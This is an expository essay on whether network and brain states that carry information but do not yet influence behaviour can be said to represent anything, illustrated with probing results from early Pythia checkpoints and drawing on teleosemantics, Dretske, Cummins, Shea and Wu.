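# Attributing representational content to network states that do not yet influence behaviour

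## What it means to say that an unused state represents something

While a brain or an artificial network is learning, its internal activity can carry information that does not yet affect its behaviour. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in Pythia-6.9B, a language model whose developers have published copies from throughout its training. After 512 of the 143,000 training steps, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity was 93% accurate at telling whether the subject of a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" was singular or plural. The model itself chose correctly between "is" and "are" 50% of the time, no better than chance.

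One person could say that the model represented the number of the subject at that point because the information is plainly there, while another could say that it did not because the information does nothing. They may agree about the model and differ only in how they use the word "represent". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that machine learning researchers usually mean by "representation" any internal encoding that a model can operate on. Philosophers of mind have generally also required the state to play the right kind of role in the system that contains it. An unused state carries information but does not yet influence behaviour, so it can fit the first usage without fitting the second.

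### States, vehicles and contents

*Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), calls whatever a researcher measures inside a system an "internal state", a neutral term that leaves open whether it represents anything. Examples are the signal from one small patch of cortex in a brain scan and the activation of a unit in a neural network.

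Calling such a state a representation adds two claims, which Egan (2018) distinguishes in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. The first is that there is a vehicle, the physical state or structure that does the representing. The second is that the vehicle has a content, which is how it represents things as being. In Egan's example, two physical states of an adding machine cause it to enter another. One mapping groups these physical states into numerals, and a second takes the numerals to numbers, so that the machine's last state stands for the sum of the numbers that the earlier ones stand for. Only the vehicles, such as voltages in a circuit, have causal effects. In the Pythia case, the vehicle would be a pattern of activations, and the content would be something like "the subject is plural".

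A representation's vehicle is easily confused with its content. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that machine learning researchers use "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for the content. A report that a network "has a plural feature" might therefore mean only that plural phrases push its activity in a certain direction, or it might mean that the activity is about plurality.

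A representation's content sets the condition under which it is accurate, so a representation can be wrong. In Egan's example, a state in an animal's brain means *cat*, but a large rat sets it off on a dark night, and the state misrepresents the rat as a cat. Correlation alone cannot account for such errors. Suppose that a horse in poor light produces the same activation as a dog. Landau and Keren explain that nothing in the correlations makes this activation a mistaken sign of a dog rather than an accurate sign of a dog-or-badly-lit-horse. The possibility of error is thus a standard test for content, but it is hard to apply to an unused state because researchers usually discover an error by seeing it lead to the wrong behaviour.

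For artificial networks a few more terms are necessary. A language model turns the text it receives into a list of numbers at each layer and each position, and this list is a hidden state. In Pythia-6.9B it has 4,096 entries. The last hidden state goes to the readout, a matrix with one row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) in the vocabulary. If *h* is the hidden state and *w* is the row for a token, the token's score is the dot product *h · w*. The model's choice between "are" and "is" therefore depends on a single quantity,

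*m = h · (w*<sub>are</sub> *− w*<sub>is</sub>*)*,

and "are" wins when *m* is above zero.

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one point in training, such as step 512. A learning curve plots loss or task performance against training time. For the choice between "is" and "are", the curve for Pythia-6.9B would be at 50% at that step and would not reveal any changes inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from internal states, and the 93% is a probe's score. The probe and the readout can give different results for the same hidden state because they use different directions. According to He and colleagues, the probe learns its direction from examples labelled singular or plural, while the readout has only the direction in which its rows for the two verbs differ, which early in training may not be the direction that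 separates singular from plural hidden states.

### Information, usefulness, format and use

People who say that a representation has to be useful may have several different things in mind. Baker and colleagues distinguish four.

One is simply that the state carries information, in the sense that it depends statistically on some feature of the world or the input. The usual measure is mutual information, which Yetman defines as

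*I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)*,

where *H(X)* is the entropy of *X*, its average surprise, and *H(X|Y)* is the average surprise that remains once *Y* is known. Smoke carries information about fire because fire is less surprising given smoke. In the Pythia experiment half the subjects were singular and half plural, so the number of a subject has an entropy of one bit. A classifier that is right 93% of the time leaves at most about 0.37 bits of that uncertainty, which means that the hidden state carried at least 0.63 bits about the number of the subject. Mutual information is symmetrical, however. Fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, and representation does not run in both directions like that. Anyone who wants to get from information to representation needs something further to break the symmetry.

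Baker and colleagues use "useful" in a narrower sense, to mean relevant to the system's goals. A rat looking for food in a maze doesn't need to know the texture of the walls, so an internal state with detailed information about texture is useless for that task. If the rat starts looking for a place to climb out, the same state becomes useful. Whether information is useful depends on how one describes the task and whether learning counts as part of it. For a model trained to predict the next word, information about whether the subject is singular or plural is useful whenever a verb is due.

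Useful information can still be in a format that nothing downstream could read. The standard example is the retina. Its output contains the information needed to recognise an object, since the brain has no other source for what it sees, but a simple reader could extract the object's identity only after much further processing. Researchers often count a format as usable if the information is linearly decodable, meaning that comparing a weighted sum of the activities with a threshold is enough to recover it. They restrict the decoder in this way because a powerful enough one would do the missing processing itself. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes the worry that a more complex probe may infer features "that are not actually used by the network". Even so, whether a format is usable depends on the reader. For example, an encrypted file is usable to anyone who holds the key.

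Finally, a state is actually used if it causally affects later processing or behaviour. A state can carry relevant information in an easily decoded form without having such an effect, so Baker and colleagues treat actual use as a separate aspect.

A state's causal effect on behaviour must also depend on the information the state carries. Yetman compares using a street map of Toronto to find the way with using it to mop up spilled milk. The map makes a difference in both cases, but only the navigator's behaviour depends on the map in a way that fits what it shows about the streets. Baker and colleagues draw a similar contrast with frogs. A stroke might disrupt a frog's snapping at prey, and so might stimulation of exactly those neurons that normally respond to a worm, but only the stimulated frog behaves as if a worm were there. A researcher who finds that disturbing a state disturbs behaviour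 therefore still has to show that the effect depends on the information in question.

### Three levels of representation

Baker and colleagues build three conceptions of representation from these aspects. They call them levels, though they do not mean that the higher ones are more correct. The levels serve different kinds of research, and each hides something that another shows.

At Level 1, representation as information, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, provided that the dependence is not spurious. Activity in a network's hidden layers represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. This usage is common in machine learning. It lets researchers study the mathematical properties of encodings, such as whether an encoding keeps everything relevant to a task and discards the rest, without first arguing that the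 encodings are representations in a stronger sense. It also means that an empirical test only has to show the dependence.

A drawback of Level 1 is that it cannot account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. At first this person reaches to the left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system has misrepresented where they are. Yet the statistical dependence between the scene and the internal state is as strong as it is in anyone else, so information alone gives no reason to speak of error. Information also doesn't determine a single content. A cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, and a scrap of texture, and at Level 1 it represents all of them. Level 1 also includes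 many cases that few people would call representation. For example, it implies that green leaves represent past sunlight.

The hidden state in Pythia at step 512 passes at this level easily. It carries information about the number of the subject.

Level 2, representation as usable, requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could feasibly use, and usually both. In a typical study, researchers train a linear decoder on recordings from a brain area or a network layer and test what information it can recover. Such work supports explanations of how a system might do what it does. In the human brain, for instance, a linear decoder can detect from activity in the fusiform face area whether a person is looking at a face, but individual identity is easier to decode further forward in the temporal lobe. This suggests where to look for the mechanism that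 recognises individuals.

Level 2 also captures a kind of progress that Level 1 would miss. Processing cannot add information about the input, so the later stages of the visual system carry no more of it than the retina does, but they make more of it usable. Similarly, a network's encoding of some property may become easier to read during training while its outputs stay the same.

Level 2 also allows for errors. Many people see faces in electrical outlets. If the face area's task is to help identify other humans, then a face-like response to an outlet is a misrepresentation rather than a correct response to the broader class of faces-or-outlets. But this conclusion depends on an assumption about what the area is for. Researchers who describe the animal's task differently, or who allow the brain a different kind of decoder, will reach different conclusions about what the area represents, and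 nothing at Level 2 decides between them. The more serious gap is causal, because a decoder shows what some reader could extract but not whether the system contains such a reader.

Pythia's hidden state also passes at Level 2. The subject's grammatical number matters for predicting verbs, and a linear probe recovers it. The assumption about format is safer here than in most brain areas because the next component, the readout, is itself linear.

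At Level 3, representation as used, a state must play a causal role, and researchers look for its content mainly in its normal effects. This lets them explain how a system works. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. No decoder could supply this kind of evidence. Researchers can also trace an error to its source. In the person with the prism glasses, the visual system still carries information about the object's position, and the error arises in how that information leads to a reach.

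Area MT, a region of visual cortex that responds to motion, illustrates the difference between carrying information and being used. Neuroscientists regard it as representing direction because interventions there change monkeys' judgements about which way a field of dots is moving. But an experiment by Liu and Pack, described by McGill University, found that MT's contribution to the task depended on the subjects' training. Subjects who had practised with moving lines could still perceive motion perfectly while MT was temporarily inactivated. Those who had practised with moving dots became blind to motion when MT was inactivated, even when they were shown lines instead of dots. Nobody could have worked out which group an animal belonged to just from finding that the area responds to motion.

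Level 3 has its own limitations. Causal roles are hard to establish in a brain, where an intervention often affects a whole region at once. Finding a causal role may also leave the content open. After decades of work on the frog's response to prey, researchers still dispute whether the relevant state means something like "frog food" or "small moving object". The most important limitation for unused states is that Level 3 counts only states with a causal role in behaviour, so it cannot cover a state before it acquires one. Baker and colleagues give the example of a traveller who memorises a sentence in a foreign language purely by its sound. At first the stored pattern does not help the traveller understand or answer anybody. As the traveller learns the language, the same pattern begins to guide replies that are sensitive to what the sentence means. Baker and colleagues recommend Level 2 for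 such cases.

The opening case fails the Level 3 standard, at least judging by the verbs. The model chose between them no better than chance, which doesn't suggest that the subject's number guided its choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this failure means that the state had no content or only that it had content the model wasn't using.

Scientists do not always say which level they mean, and sometimes they have two in mind. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representations and at which level they published. Some people thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was informal and small, but it fits a familiar pattern in which papers show that information can be decoded and hint that the brain or the network uses it.

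### What "does not yet influence behaviour" can mean

The definition of an unused state is also ambiguous, because a state may fail to influence behaviour in at least four ways, each of which needs different evidence.

In the most extreme case the state has no effect on anything downstream. Linear algebra shows how activity can vary freely and make no difference. Suppose that an output is the sum of two neurons' activities. If one rises by some amount and the other falls by the same amount, the output does not change. *Constraints on neural redundancy* (2018) applies this idea to a brain-computer interface, in which a matrix *B* converts ten numbers summarising neural activity into the two components of a cursor's velocity. For any pattern *y* in the null space of *B*,

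*Bx = B(x + y)*,

whatever the current activity *x* may be. Eight of the ten dimensions are of this kind. Information confined to them cannot move the cursor, and this is a matter of proof, because the experimenters built the interface and know the matrix.

The proof covers only the cursor. Other parts of the brain receive signals from the same neurons through unmapped connections, and they may well respond to activity that does not affect the cursor. The same limit applies to Pythia. A change in the hidden state at right angles to the difference between the rows for "are" and "is" does not affect the choice between those two words, but it may raise or lower the scores of thousands of other tokens. The claim that a state affects nothing is much stronger than the claim that it does not affect the response under study.

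A state may also affect later processing without affecting the output, or without affecting it yet. Baker and colleagues mention prefrontal neurons that hold an item in working memory. If the item turns out not to call for any action, an observer will see no trace of it in behaviour, although the memory system was using the neurons' activity all along. Preparation for movement is perhaps a related case. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (2024) describes how, before a movement begins, activity in motor cortex builds up in "movement-null" dimensions, which are orthogonal to those that resemble muscle activity. The study applied the same analysis to regions across the brain in animals that responded by licking. The geometry alone establishes only that activity in the null dimensions does not directly drive the movement. A natural reading is that this activity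 helps to prepare the movement, but showing that something else in the brain reads it requires other evidence. On the criteria of Level 3, a state with purely internal effects can still count as used, so long as one accepts a subsystem as its user.

Other states do affect the output, but another process outweighs their effect. Suppose Pythia's readout favoured "is" by three units whatever the subject, and a plural subject shifted the comparison by one unit towards "are". The model would choose "is" every time. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, its accuracy would be exactly 50%, even though whether the subject was singular or plural would affect the verbs' scores on every trial. Accuracy alone therefore cannot establish that a state has no influence.

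He and colleagues found something similar in an artificial set-up. They took hidden states from step 1,000 of the smaller Pythia-1B and decoded them with a reconstruction of the readout from the end of training. For a prompt such as "84 is greater than", this combination was correct if it preferred a smaller number, such as 64, to 84 itself. It was correct on about 51% of items. When they removed the eight directions in the readout that contributed most to the correct answer, accuracy dropped to about 8%. Before their removal, other directions had counteracted them about equally. No model ever ran with that pairing of hidden state and readout, so the result shows that influences can cancel, but not how often they do so in ordinary training.

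The remaining possibility is that a state affects learning and has no effect on present performance. In a language model the mechanism is easy to write down. Training lowers the loss on the next token, and under plain gradient descent each example changes the readout row of token *v* by

*Δw*<sub>v</sub> *= η (y*<sub>v</sub> *− p*<sub>v</sub>*) h*,

where *η* is the learning rate, *p*<sub>v</sub> is the probability that the model gave the token, and *y*<sub>v</sub> is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. The row for the correct token moves towards the hidden state, and every other row moves away from it, as He and colleagues describe. The hidden state *h* appears in this formula whole, including any part of it that made no difference to the model's choice. If "are" tends to follow plural subjects and "is" singular ones, repeated updates pull the two rows apart along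 the direction in which plural and singular hidden states differ. Information about number that the readout could not use at one step thereby helps to shape a readout that can use it later.

These conditions can hold at the same time. In an early checkpoint, information about whether the subject is singular or plural might change the verb scores too little to affect which verb the network chooses. In the same training step, it might also alter the weights that will eventually let it affect that choice.

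## Whether a state can have content before anything uses it

Whether Pythia's early hidden states represented the subject's grammatical number before the model used that information to choose a verb depends on where content comes from. A state can have content that nothing uses if its structure is what gives it content. But if content comes from a function the state acquired through selection or training, a state without such a function has no content.

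Suppose a walker follows the footpaths on a map without knowing that its small blue triangles mark springs. After finding water at several of the marked spots, the walker works out what the triangles mean and starts using them to plan walks. Most people would say that the triangles represented springs all along. An internal state has no mapmaker to give it a meaning, though, and philosophers disagree about whether it too can have content before anything uses it.

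### The argument from unexploited content

*Representation and Unexploited Content* (Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues, 2006) argues that a state can have content before anything uses it. The paper defines unexploited content as content that a representation has but that the system containing it cannot currently exploit. Its example, according to a review of *Teleosemantics*, the anthology in which it appeared, is a topographic map whose owner doesn't understand how it shows relief. The owner can exploit what the map shows about compass directions but not what it shows about heights. Cummins and colleagues think that most representations, including those in our brains, have some unexploited content.

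Their target is teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on the function that a state was selected or trained to serve. In numbered steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system can come to exploit something in a representation that it could not exploit before.
2. Neither learning nor natural selection can favour a representation for carrying a useful content unless the representation already carries that content.
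3. So the representation has the content before the system can exploit it (from 1 and 2).
4. According to teleosemantics, a state has a content only if learning or selection has favoured a use of the state that depends on that content.
5. Before the system can exploit the content, learning and selection have not yet favoured any such use.
6. So teleosemantics implies that the representation lacks the content during this interval (from 4 and 5).
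7. Steps 3 and 6 contradict each other, so teleosemantics is wrong about content.

Step 1 is hard to deny, since the walker does exactly this. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is appealing because selection cannot favour a brain state for its future benefits. A state that might one day match something useful gives an animal no advantage now.

Cummins and colleagues suspect that other philosophers missed unexploited content because they did not separate representation from indication. A low-fuel light indicates that the tank is nearly empty because a nearly empty tank switches it on. The light could have had any shape or colour, and once a driver knows what it means, there is nothing more in it to learn. A map represents a place by having a structure that matches the place's own. It can match the place in many respects at once, so it can have far more content than any one reader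 uses.

Yates (2012), reviewing Cummins's *The World in the Head*, explains that for Cummins the kind of representation involved in concepts depends on an isomorphism, a one-to-one match of structure, like the one between a map and its terrain. Such representations are more or less accurate, rather than simply true or false, depending on how closely their structure matches whatever the system applies them to. Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, summarizes Cummins's position as the view that a representation's form determines its content. On that view, use adds nothing to a state's content, so a state can have content before anything uses it.

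The distinction also affects how well the argument applies to Pythia. The difference between singular and plural has almost no internal structure, so a hidden-state direction that separates them looks more like the fuel light than the map. By Cummins's standards, it may be an unused indicator rather than a representation with unexploited content. The argument would apply more naturally to a state with many parts whose relations to one another match those among many things.

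### How teleosemantics ties content to selection

Teleosemantics borrows its idea of function from biology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, its defenders usually hold that an item's function is whatever earlier items of its type did that caused the type to be selected. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but we have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so only the pumping is their function. A heart too diseased to pump still has this function. Functions therefore set a standard that an item can fail to meet, which teleosemanticists use to explain how a representation can be wrong.

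Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Papineau (2017), in a chapter also called *Teleosemantics*, takes the truth condition of each call to be the circumstance in which the response would help the monkey survive. The leopard call is about leopards because a tree is a good place to be when a leopard is near, and a monkey that gives the call when there is no leopard has made a false report.

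Ruth Millikan applies the same analysis inside a single animal. In Millikan's theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer. In a frog, the producer is the visual system, which enters a certain state when something small, dark and moving appears, and the consumer is the machinery that shoots out the tongue. The state's content is whatever has to be present for that machinery to do its job in the way that explains why frogs still have it. Tongue-strikes helped earlier frogs survive when they caught food, so the state means that there is food where the moving thing appeared.

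Step 4 of the argument fits a theory like this well. If a state has no consumer, there is no job for it to help with, and so nothing that has to be present for the job to succeed. Karen Neander's version gives the producer a larger role. If selection favoured a visual system for going into a certain state in response to red, then the system has the function of doing so, and the state represents red. Neander can therefore allow a state's content to depend less on its current effects.

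Several teleosemanticists count learning within one lifetime as a form of selection that can produce functions, so the theory could be applied to artificial networks. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, calls such views "backward-looking" because they ground content in a system's evolutionary or learning history.

### Dretske on how learning recruits an indicator

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is the version that deals most directly with the interval before use. Dretske starts from indication, which he defines strictly. A state of type *R* indicates a condition *C* only if *C* obtains and, given suitable background conditions,

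*P(C | R) = 1*.

If *R* occurs without *C*, then *R* did not indicate *C* on that occasion, so indication cannot be mistaken. A representation can be mistaken because it is a state with the function of indicating something, and it can fail to perform this function.

Learning turns an indicator into a representation. A young bird might have an internal state that occurs only when a striped, stinging insect is in view. At first the state does not affect the bird's behaviour. After the bird eats a few of these insects and gets stung, learning connects the state to avoidance. The connection forms because the state indicates stinging insects. If the state had occurred at random, avoiding food whenever it occurred would not have prevented any stings. From then on the state has the function of indicating stinging insects, and it represents them.

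Dretske thus accepts that the state indicated stinging insects before the bird used it, and that this explains why the bird came to use it. But he thinks the state gained content only when it was recruited to guide behaviour, because content should help to explain behaviour. The fact that the state indicates stinging insects does not help to explain why the bird avoids them until that fact has shaped the bird's wiring.

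Under Dretske's strict definition of indication, a hidden state that usually but not always occurs with plural subjects does not indicate plurality, so learning has no indicator to recruit. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that natural selection often uses weaker correlations, and the same seems true of gradient descent, which can reduce the loss with any signal that improves the model's predictions. The recruitment account still works if one replaces strict indication with reliable correlation.

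Another difficulty concerns states that no learning has shaped. In 1986 Dretske held that a state could have determinate content only through conditioning, which seems to rule out representations from innate sensory systems. By 1988 he appears to have dropped that requirement, but he still held that only learning produces the kind of content that explains behaviour.

### Shea on correspondences that nothing exploits yet

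Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, keeps Dretske's idea that learning makes use of existing relations, and specifies more exactly when a relation is ready for use. The clearest example is the rat's map of its surroundings. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular locations. As the rat explores, learning links cells that fire one after another, so that activity in one tends to set off the next. These links correspond to closeness between places, and the rat can then use them to work out a short route to food.

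Shea calls a correspondence between a relation *V* among vehicles and a relation *H* among things in the world exploitable when two conditions hold:

- processing in the system is systematically sensitive to *V*;
- *H*, and the things it relates, matter to the system's tasks.

The correspondence gives the vehicles content when it also helps explain how the system performs those tasks, and does so directly rather than through another correspondence. In the rat, *V* is the tendency of one place cell to activate another, and *H* is closeness in space.

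Before the rat has explored, the cells already respond to locations but are not yet linked to each other. Shea grants that the rat "already has something useful" and that one could call it exploitable in a broad sense. He uses a separate term, "potentially exploitable", for correspondences that a system could readily come to use, either by building a new relation among its vehicles or by making later processing sensitive to an existing one. Potential exploitability comes in degrees, and he does not think it suffices for content.

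Children learning to count are another example. The sounds "one", "two" and "three" stand in a relation that matches the order of the numbers, but this relation has no significance for a child who has never heard them recited. Learning the sequence by rote creates a new relation between the words for the child, because each word tends to bring the next one to mind. The child can then use this new relation in learning to count things.

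Many correspondences that look obvious to an observer play no part in how the system works. The direction and length of a honeybee's dance vary systematically with the position of nectar. Other bees use each dance to find out where to fly, but they do not compare one dance with another, so they do not use the match between relations among dances and relations among places. The layout of neurons in the primary visual cortex matches the layout of the retina, but scientists still debate whether later processing is sensitive to where those neurons are.

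Shea's account challenges step 2 of the argument, because a correspondence does not always exist before the system uses it. Feedback can create a structure and make later processing sensitive to it in the same course of learning. Shea mentions trained neural networks as an example. In such cases, there is no interval in which the correspondence exists but is unused, as Cummins and colleagues' argument requires. Experiments are needed to establish how often such an interval occurs.

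Shea nonetheless agrees with Cummins and colleagues that content depends partly on an exploitable relation between a state and what it represents. He requires some such relation to hold while feedback is establishing the behaviour. As he reads them, Millikan and Papineau let content depend only on the behaviour that a state prompts and the conditions under which that behaviour succeeds. Shea argues that attributing content without the relation only sorts states by their effects, whereas content that includes it helps to explain how the system managed to succeed.

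The same account explains why a state often comes to represent the things that caused it to develop. When we meet someone, seeing their face produces a new state that lets us recognise it later, and that state represents the person. Similarly, Shea earlier described how training a neural network forms clusters in the space of hidden-layer activity, which come to represent properties of the samples that shaped them. On this view the vehicle and its content develop together. So when Pythia eventually uses its information about subjects to choose verbs, the state will represent the subject's number, but this later use does not give the state that content at step 512.

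### Trying the replies on the map

The simplest reply to Cummins and colleagues is that only information or structure exists before use. Learning requires the triangles to be where the springs are, but they could be there without meaning anything. A teleosemanticist can accept step 2 if "content" there means a useful correspondence, and can then say that step 3 doesn't establish the kind of content denied in step 6.

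The walker's map has a standard of correctness because its makers adopted a convention and other people read it. A triangle printed where there is no spring would therefore be a mistake whether or not the walker could read it, so the map is not the counterexample to this reply that it seems to be. Suppose instead that damp has left twenty rust spots on the map and that by chance nineteen of them fall on springs. The walker could learn to find water from the spots about as well as from the triangles, but until that happens, nothing makes the twentieth spot an error. Internal states are like the spots in this respect. Shea points out that words can get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who use them, but thoughts cannot get theirs that way without a regress.

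Cummins and colleagues anticipated this reply. The anthology's reviewer thinks their best answer is that correspondence "ultimately does the work" in theories that explain cognition by representation, so it deserves to be called content. But the reviewer asks how it can do so when a state misrepresents, since the correspondence is then absent.

Cummins's distinction between a representation's content and its target could explain how a spot can be wrong before the walker pays any attention to the spots, but only if something has already settled that the spots concern springs. On his account, a representation's structure fixes its content, its target is what the system applies it to, and an error is a mismatch between the two. The walker already applies the sheet to this valley, so perhaps a spot with no spring beneath it already fails to match the valley. But applying the sheet to the valley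 does not settle which features of the valley the spots should match. If they should match oak trees, most of them may be wrong, and if they should match places twenty metres above sea level, perhaps all of them are.

Another way to defend teleosemantics is to deny step 5 and argue that the state already had a use somewhere in the system. The walker may have relied on the triangles without understanding them, for example by remembering that the path forks just after the second one. But that use depends only on where the triangles are on the paper, and they would have served it equally well if they had marked telephone boxes. It gives the triangles some content, but not content about springs. The reply is stronger if the earlier use also depended on the springs. If the walker had noticed that the ground near triangles was always boggy and had been avoiding it, the triangles would have been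 guiding behaviour because there was water there.

Whether a state in a language model already has a use is an empirical question. A state that carries information about grammatical number might help the model predict "they" or "it" before it helps the model choose between "is" and "are". If so, the state already had a use that depended on number, and a teleosemanticist could date its content from that use.

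A state's effect on learning should count as a use only if it meets a further condition, such as depending on the state's carrying the particular information in question. Otherwise, every non-zero entry in the hidden state would count as in use from the first training step, including entries that carry nothing of value, because gradient descent includes the whole hidden state in each change to the readout.

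A teleosemanticist can also locate the function in the mechanism that produces the state. Millikan holds that a new item can derive a function from the mechanism that made it. A bee may dance at an angle that no bee has used before, and the dance can still represent nectar in the corresponding direction because a general rule matches dances to directions. This changes step 4, because the history of favoured use may belong to the mechanism, and the particular state need not have any use of its own.

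This reply gives the answer most people would expect about the walker's map. Surveyors print triangles where there are springs, and the practice has lasted because readers use the triangles to find water. This triangle therefore represents a spring even though its owner can't read it, and a misplaced triangle is an error. The rust spots have no content because the damp that caused them has no such function. The triangle has content before this walker uses it, but that content still depends on other readers' use of such triangles.

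Whether an unused internal state is like a triangle or a rust spot then depends on its history. Evolution may have favoured a visual system for producing states that track certain features, in which case a state in an infant's brain could have content before the infant does anything with it. In a language model, training has adjusted the layers that produce the hidden states, so by step 512 those layers have a short history of the right general kind. Showing that training favoured them for responding to number in particular would take further evidence. If the random initial weights happened to produce states that differed between singular and plural subjects, those states would have no function of this sort. The reply also doesn't cover the first mechanism of its kind in evolution, whose states had no function to inherit because selection had not yet acted on it, so the teleosemanticist has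 to appeal to information in that case.

### Whether dropping use makes representation too cheap

The remaining reply is that a requirement of use is what keeps almost everything from counting as a representation. Matching structures are extremely easy to find. Take any vehicles *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>n</sub>, any equally numerous things *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>, and any relation *H* among those things. Pair each vehicle with one thing, and define a relation *V* among the vehicles so that

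*V(v*<sub>i</sub>*, v*<sub>j</sub>*)* holds exactly when *H(x*<sub>i</sub>*, x*<sub>j</sub>*)* holds.

By construction, *V* mirrors *H* perfectly. Twenty marks and twenty springs can be paired in 20!, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, ways, and every one of them yields a perfect match. Shea illustrates the problem with the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London, which under some pairing already corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. The British still went to great expense to survey India. The survey produced maps on which distances matched distances on the ground. People readily respond to distances on a map, and the distances on the ground mattered to the colonial regime.

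Many philosophers therefore build use into the definition. Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation, roughly, as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence to accomplish a task, though he doubts that the concept can play the theoretical role others have recently given it. Shea's earlier paper, *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that an isomorphism must be used, and hence usable, to play a part in a theory of content.

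Cummins accepts the consequence that these definitions are meant to avoid, which is that representation is everywhere because isomorphism is everywhere. According to Yates, Cummins thinks this will worry only people who confuse content with target. The pebbles can represent India and a great many other things without harm, because no system applies them to India. This position is consistent, but it makes the original claim much less interesting, because if nearly any state has nearly any content, finding that an unused state has a certain content reveals almost nothing about that state.

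Requiring use also has drawbacks. On the walker's map, it rightly excludes the creases in the paper, but it also excludes the triangles, at least if we consider only this walker's use of them. One way to separate the two might be to ask whether the walker could easily learn to use them. To use the triangles, the walker need only learn that a triangle means a spring. To get from the creases to the springs, the walker would need a table listing the position of every spring, and the table would then provide all the information about where the springs are. This middle position resembles the usable level of representation that Baker and colleagues recommend for cases of learning. However, ease of learning is a matter of degree, so the boundary of representation will be vague.

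Cummins's example of a driverless car, which Shea discusses at length, shows where these positions differ. As the car moves, its back axle pulls a card through it, and a pin running in a slot in the card steers the wheels. The car gets through any track whose bends match the slot. Suppose the card had a second slot that matched a different track but had no pin in it. For Cummins, the card would already represent the second track. On Shea's account it would not, although moving the pin to the second slot would be enough to make that correspondence exploitable.

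Use alone may also not be enough to give a state content. William Ramsey objected that Dretske's theory counts too many states as representations, because learning can recruit a state as a cause of behaviour without making it a representation in any interesting sense. Shea responds by adding requirements, including that the system produce the same outcome in response to different inputs. A plant that closes its flowers in the evening only because the temperature has dropped does not represent the time of day. If the plant also responds to fading light, he thinks its internal processes could well represent the time of day.

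### The presupposition problem

The replies so far assume that we know what it is for a system to use a state. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the main theories of content take this for granted at the point where they most need to explain it. Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have representations, and sets three conditions for a state to count as one. The state must stand for some feature, later processing must be sensitive to what the state is about, and the state must be able to misrepresent in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation.

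Wu accepts that natural selection does not presuppose representation, but argues that teleosemantics does, through its idea of downstream use. Selection can favour a state for guiding behaviour only if the organism already has processes organised to be guided by such states, and the origin of that organisation is what needs explaining. Dretske's theory has the same difficulty with the learning period, because an indicator can acquire its function only in a system with the right causal architecture. If a theorist explains a representation *R* by an earlier organisation *R\**, then *R\** needs an explanation too, and so on. If *R\** is said to be innate, the same question arises about the evolution of the species.

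Wu answers the natural objection that every explanation has to stop somewhere by arguing that some stopping places are worse than others. Early geneticists could leave the gene unexplained because they were explaining inheritance, not genes, but someone explaining the origin of the first replicator cannot start from genetic replication. Wu concludes that an adequate theory must describe the system before the transition to representation without assuming that it already has representations, and must explain the transition in terms of that description.

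Cummins and colleagues infer that content exists before use, whereas Wu infers only that existing theories can't explain how the use of content began. Wu's argument has little bearing on the walker, who can already read most of the map. Learning one more symbol belongs to what Wu calls the concept learning problem, which arises for systems that already have representations. An animal learning a new distinction already has them too, but a newly initialised network may not.

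Wu's case seems weaker against Dretske and Shea than against theories that leave "use" unanalysed. One can describe the bird before learning without mentioning content: a state occurs when stinging insects are near, the state has connections that could affect movement, and stings change the strength of those connections. Shea likewise describes a system's tasks in non-semantic terms, as outcomes that the system produces in various conditions and that feedback has stabilised. If being a representation just is meeting such conditions, representation begins when a system first meets them all. Wu objects that a physical description does not explain why the states count as representations, and that Shea's demand for a suitable architecture reintroduces the presupposition. But on these theories, the states count as representations because they meet the conditions. To reject that answer, Wu would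 have to show that one of the conditions implicitly relies on content.

Wu also uses large language models to illustrate how a system might be fluent without such representations, citing evaluations from 2023 and 2024 in which models did worse when familiar associations did not match logical structure. The models tested were much weaker than current ones, and Wu's main argument does not depend on these results.

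### Where the parties disagree about more than a word

Part of the dispute is verbal. Cummins and Dretske could agree that the rust spots coincide with springs, that the walker ignores them, and that the walker later learns to use them because of the coincidence. One would call what was there beforehand content and the other would call it information. Steps 3 and 6 would then use "content" in different senses and no longer contradict each other. Shea similarly thinks that critics who accept all the relations and functions in his theory, and object only to calling the result representation, have conceded everything that matters. *Radicalizing Enactivism? Not Yet…*, a post on the Brains blog, asks whether philosophers who want to reserve "representation" for language would mind if scientists said "schmepresentations" instead. Simms goes further and suggests there may be two kinds of content,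 one that belongs to a representation's form and another that it gains through its role in cognition.

The disagreement about error is substantive. Suppose that at step 512 the hidden state for "The keys to the cabinet" falls on the singular side of the probe's boundary. If the mechanism that produced the state has the function of tracking number, the state is mistaken. Dretske would say that the state correlates imperfectly with number but is not mistaken, because learning has not yet given it a function. The probe's score is the same on either view, because it is measured against the researcher's labels. The score therefore doesn't settle whether the network has its own standard of correctness, which depends partly on the history of its weights.

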